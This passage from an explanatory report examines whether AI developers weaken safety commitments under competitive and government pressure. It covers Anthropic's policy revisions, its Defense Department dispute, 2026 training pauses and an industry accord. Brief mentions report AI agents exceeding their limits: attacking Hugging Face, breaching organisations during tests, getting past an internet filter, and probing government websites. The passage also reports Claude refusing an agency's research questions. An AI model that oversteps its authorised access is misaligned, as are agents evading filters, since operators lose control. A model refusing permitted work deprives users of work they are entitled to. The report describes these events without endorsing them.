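| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
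| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the case that matters most for a race to the bottom. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor is careful, so a single careless one cancels it, as in a weakest-link problem.

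Anthropic clarified in April that it might pause in other situations too. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" doing so, which commits it only to considering a pause.

The July revision also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. If AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress constant, Anthropic won't treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic explained the change as a matter of measurement and didn't mention competitors.

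The changes haven't yet removed existing protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis whose authors at first reacted rather negatively to the changes, found that Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one safety goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters that works at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined.

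This is moderate evidence that developers weaken their promises about the future because they fear rivals, but much weaker evidence that they copy a careless rival's current practice.

### The Defense Department's terms

Developers also face pressure from powerful buyers such as the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable for them, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of their rights.

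Anthropic loosened one rule and refused to loosen another in the same week. It dropped its pause pledge on February 24, 2026. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on March 3 under two laws.

By May 1 the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their models on classified systems, so it could clearly find other suppliers. The agreements don't prove that each company accepted every lawful use without setting limits of its own.

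Anthropic sued over both designations and won one case. In August a federal judge in California called the department's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

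The appeals court split two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law didn't require hostile intent.

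Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted on November 13 that Anthropic had challenged this ruling. A week later Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He said the department didn't use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader restriction than the two exceptions Anthropic had described.

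Anthropic kept its terms and lost an adversarial buyer, which went to other suppliers. This is evidence for separate tiers. Harris and Cho also report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, although some of those users may simply have heard of Claude for the first time.

But the designation also affects contractors, who may have to remove Claude from their work for the department even if the agent only organizes files on a shared drive. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that developers may avoid adding safeguards if any that the department dislikes can lead to a designation. If they are right, one buyer could lower the standard for everyone, even if no developer copies a rival.

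The dispute was mostly about limits that a developer places on its customer, and had little to do with control features. A commander who fears that the model will refuse an order wants more control over it, and may also want a stop command and a log. The exception for autonomous weapons is more relevant to control, because such a weapon attacks without a person approving the target. But the department asked to use Claude in any lawful way, which is different from buying a weapon that nobody can stop.

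### Pauses and a shelved release

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work.

| Made public in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and riskier types of training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
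| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent had got past an internet filter during training |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic |

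In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described its August pause and said its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Accounts of the September pause differ. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to the filter incident on September 20. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

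The shelved release is the decision closest to an ordinary buyer's concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault that would have made agents harder to control.

Neither company presented these decisions as a response to a rival's pause. OpenAI's decisions mostly followed its own accidents, and fear of lawsuits may have contributed. The decisions are still evidence against the claim that competition always forces a developer to continue.

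Anthropic's delay is a better test, because a competitor was releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic held back its next training run, as well as the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

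During the delay, Anthropic continued small-scale development while it worked on protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training, with an exemption for safety research.

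Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on October 26, in its filing for an initial public offering. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But customers hardly noticed, because the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

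The lack of outside checks also affects competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is harder for firms to sustain a slower common pace when they can hide their progress from each other. Google has little reason to slow down in response to a delay it can't confirm.

In September Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had postponed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He thinks each company should decide for itself whether to slow down, so their standards would differ.

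### Following a stricter rival

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's close competitor OpenAI, then pledged to match this stricter standard.

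Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes both companies' commitments but writes that neither is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Announcing a match is easy, so the access that evaluators actually get is better evidence than the announcement.

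Amodei explains such matching partly through recruitment. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei has a stake in the conclusion and offers no figures. Anthropic gives an earlier example of matching in its February announcement, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023.

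On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan notes that it contains no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

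Meta signed the accord two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks, and was probably more willing to sign because the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. An auditor could still expose a company that breaks its own rules, but the company would mainly risk embarrassment.

Amodei evidently doesn't think the accord is enough. In November he asked Congress for compulsory tests and audits, and for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successor. Under his proposal, authorities could also block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Gan's model is a reason to prefer such a law, since in it one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

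Developers may also hesitate to agree privately on a slowdown. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that US competition law could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage companies from making an agreement when they would all rather slow down. Felstead proposes official guidance and legal protection for safety agreements.

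### How much this tells an office

The clearest weakening of a safety rule was Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge, which no rival had yet forced it to make. OpenAI promised to match a stricter rule, and developers chose different speeds through the autumn. This evidence modestly favours lasting differences over convergence on the least cautious company. But it covers only a few months and mostly concerns two companies that want a reputation for care. Their clauses about rivals are still largely untested, because neither has said that a careless competitor has taken a decisive lead.

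Readers also can't infer much about approval steps from a developer's rules about training. In August 2026 Anthropic paused its riskier training, and in the same month it made auto mode, which requires fewer approvals from programmers, the default for most new Claude Code users.

These rules affect an office's agent mainly through its base model. Better alignment could make the model more likely to stay within its limits or ask about an unlisted risk. But Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't require an office agent to have a log or a spending cap.

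Security specialists who responded to Amodei's September essay didn't want companies to wait for developers to slow down. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security recommends narrow permissions, a log of every action and a tested stop command. He also wants a person to approve anything that deletes data or moves money until the agent has a good enough record. Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase, a software company, says that having a person approve every decision would defeat much of the purpose of using agents, and he prefers fixed limits on what an agent can access and change. Several of the people quoted sell security products, but an office can apply most of this advice whichever developer trained its model.
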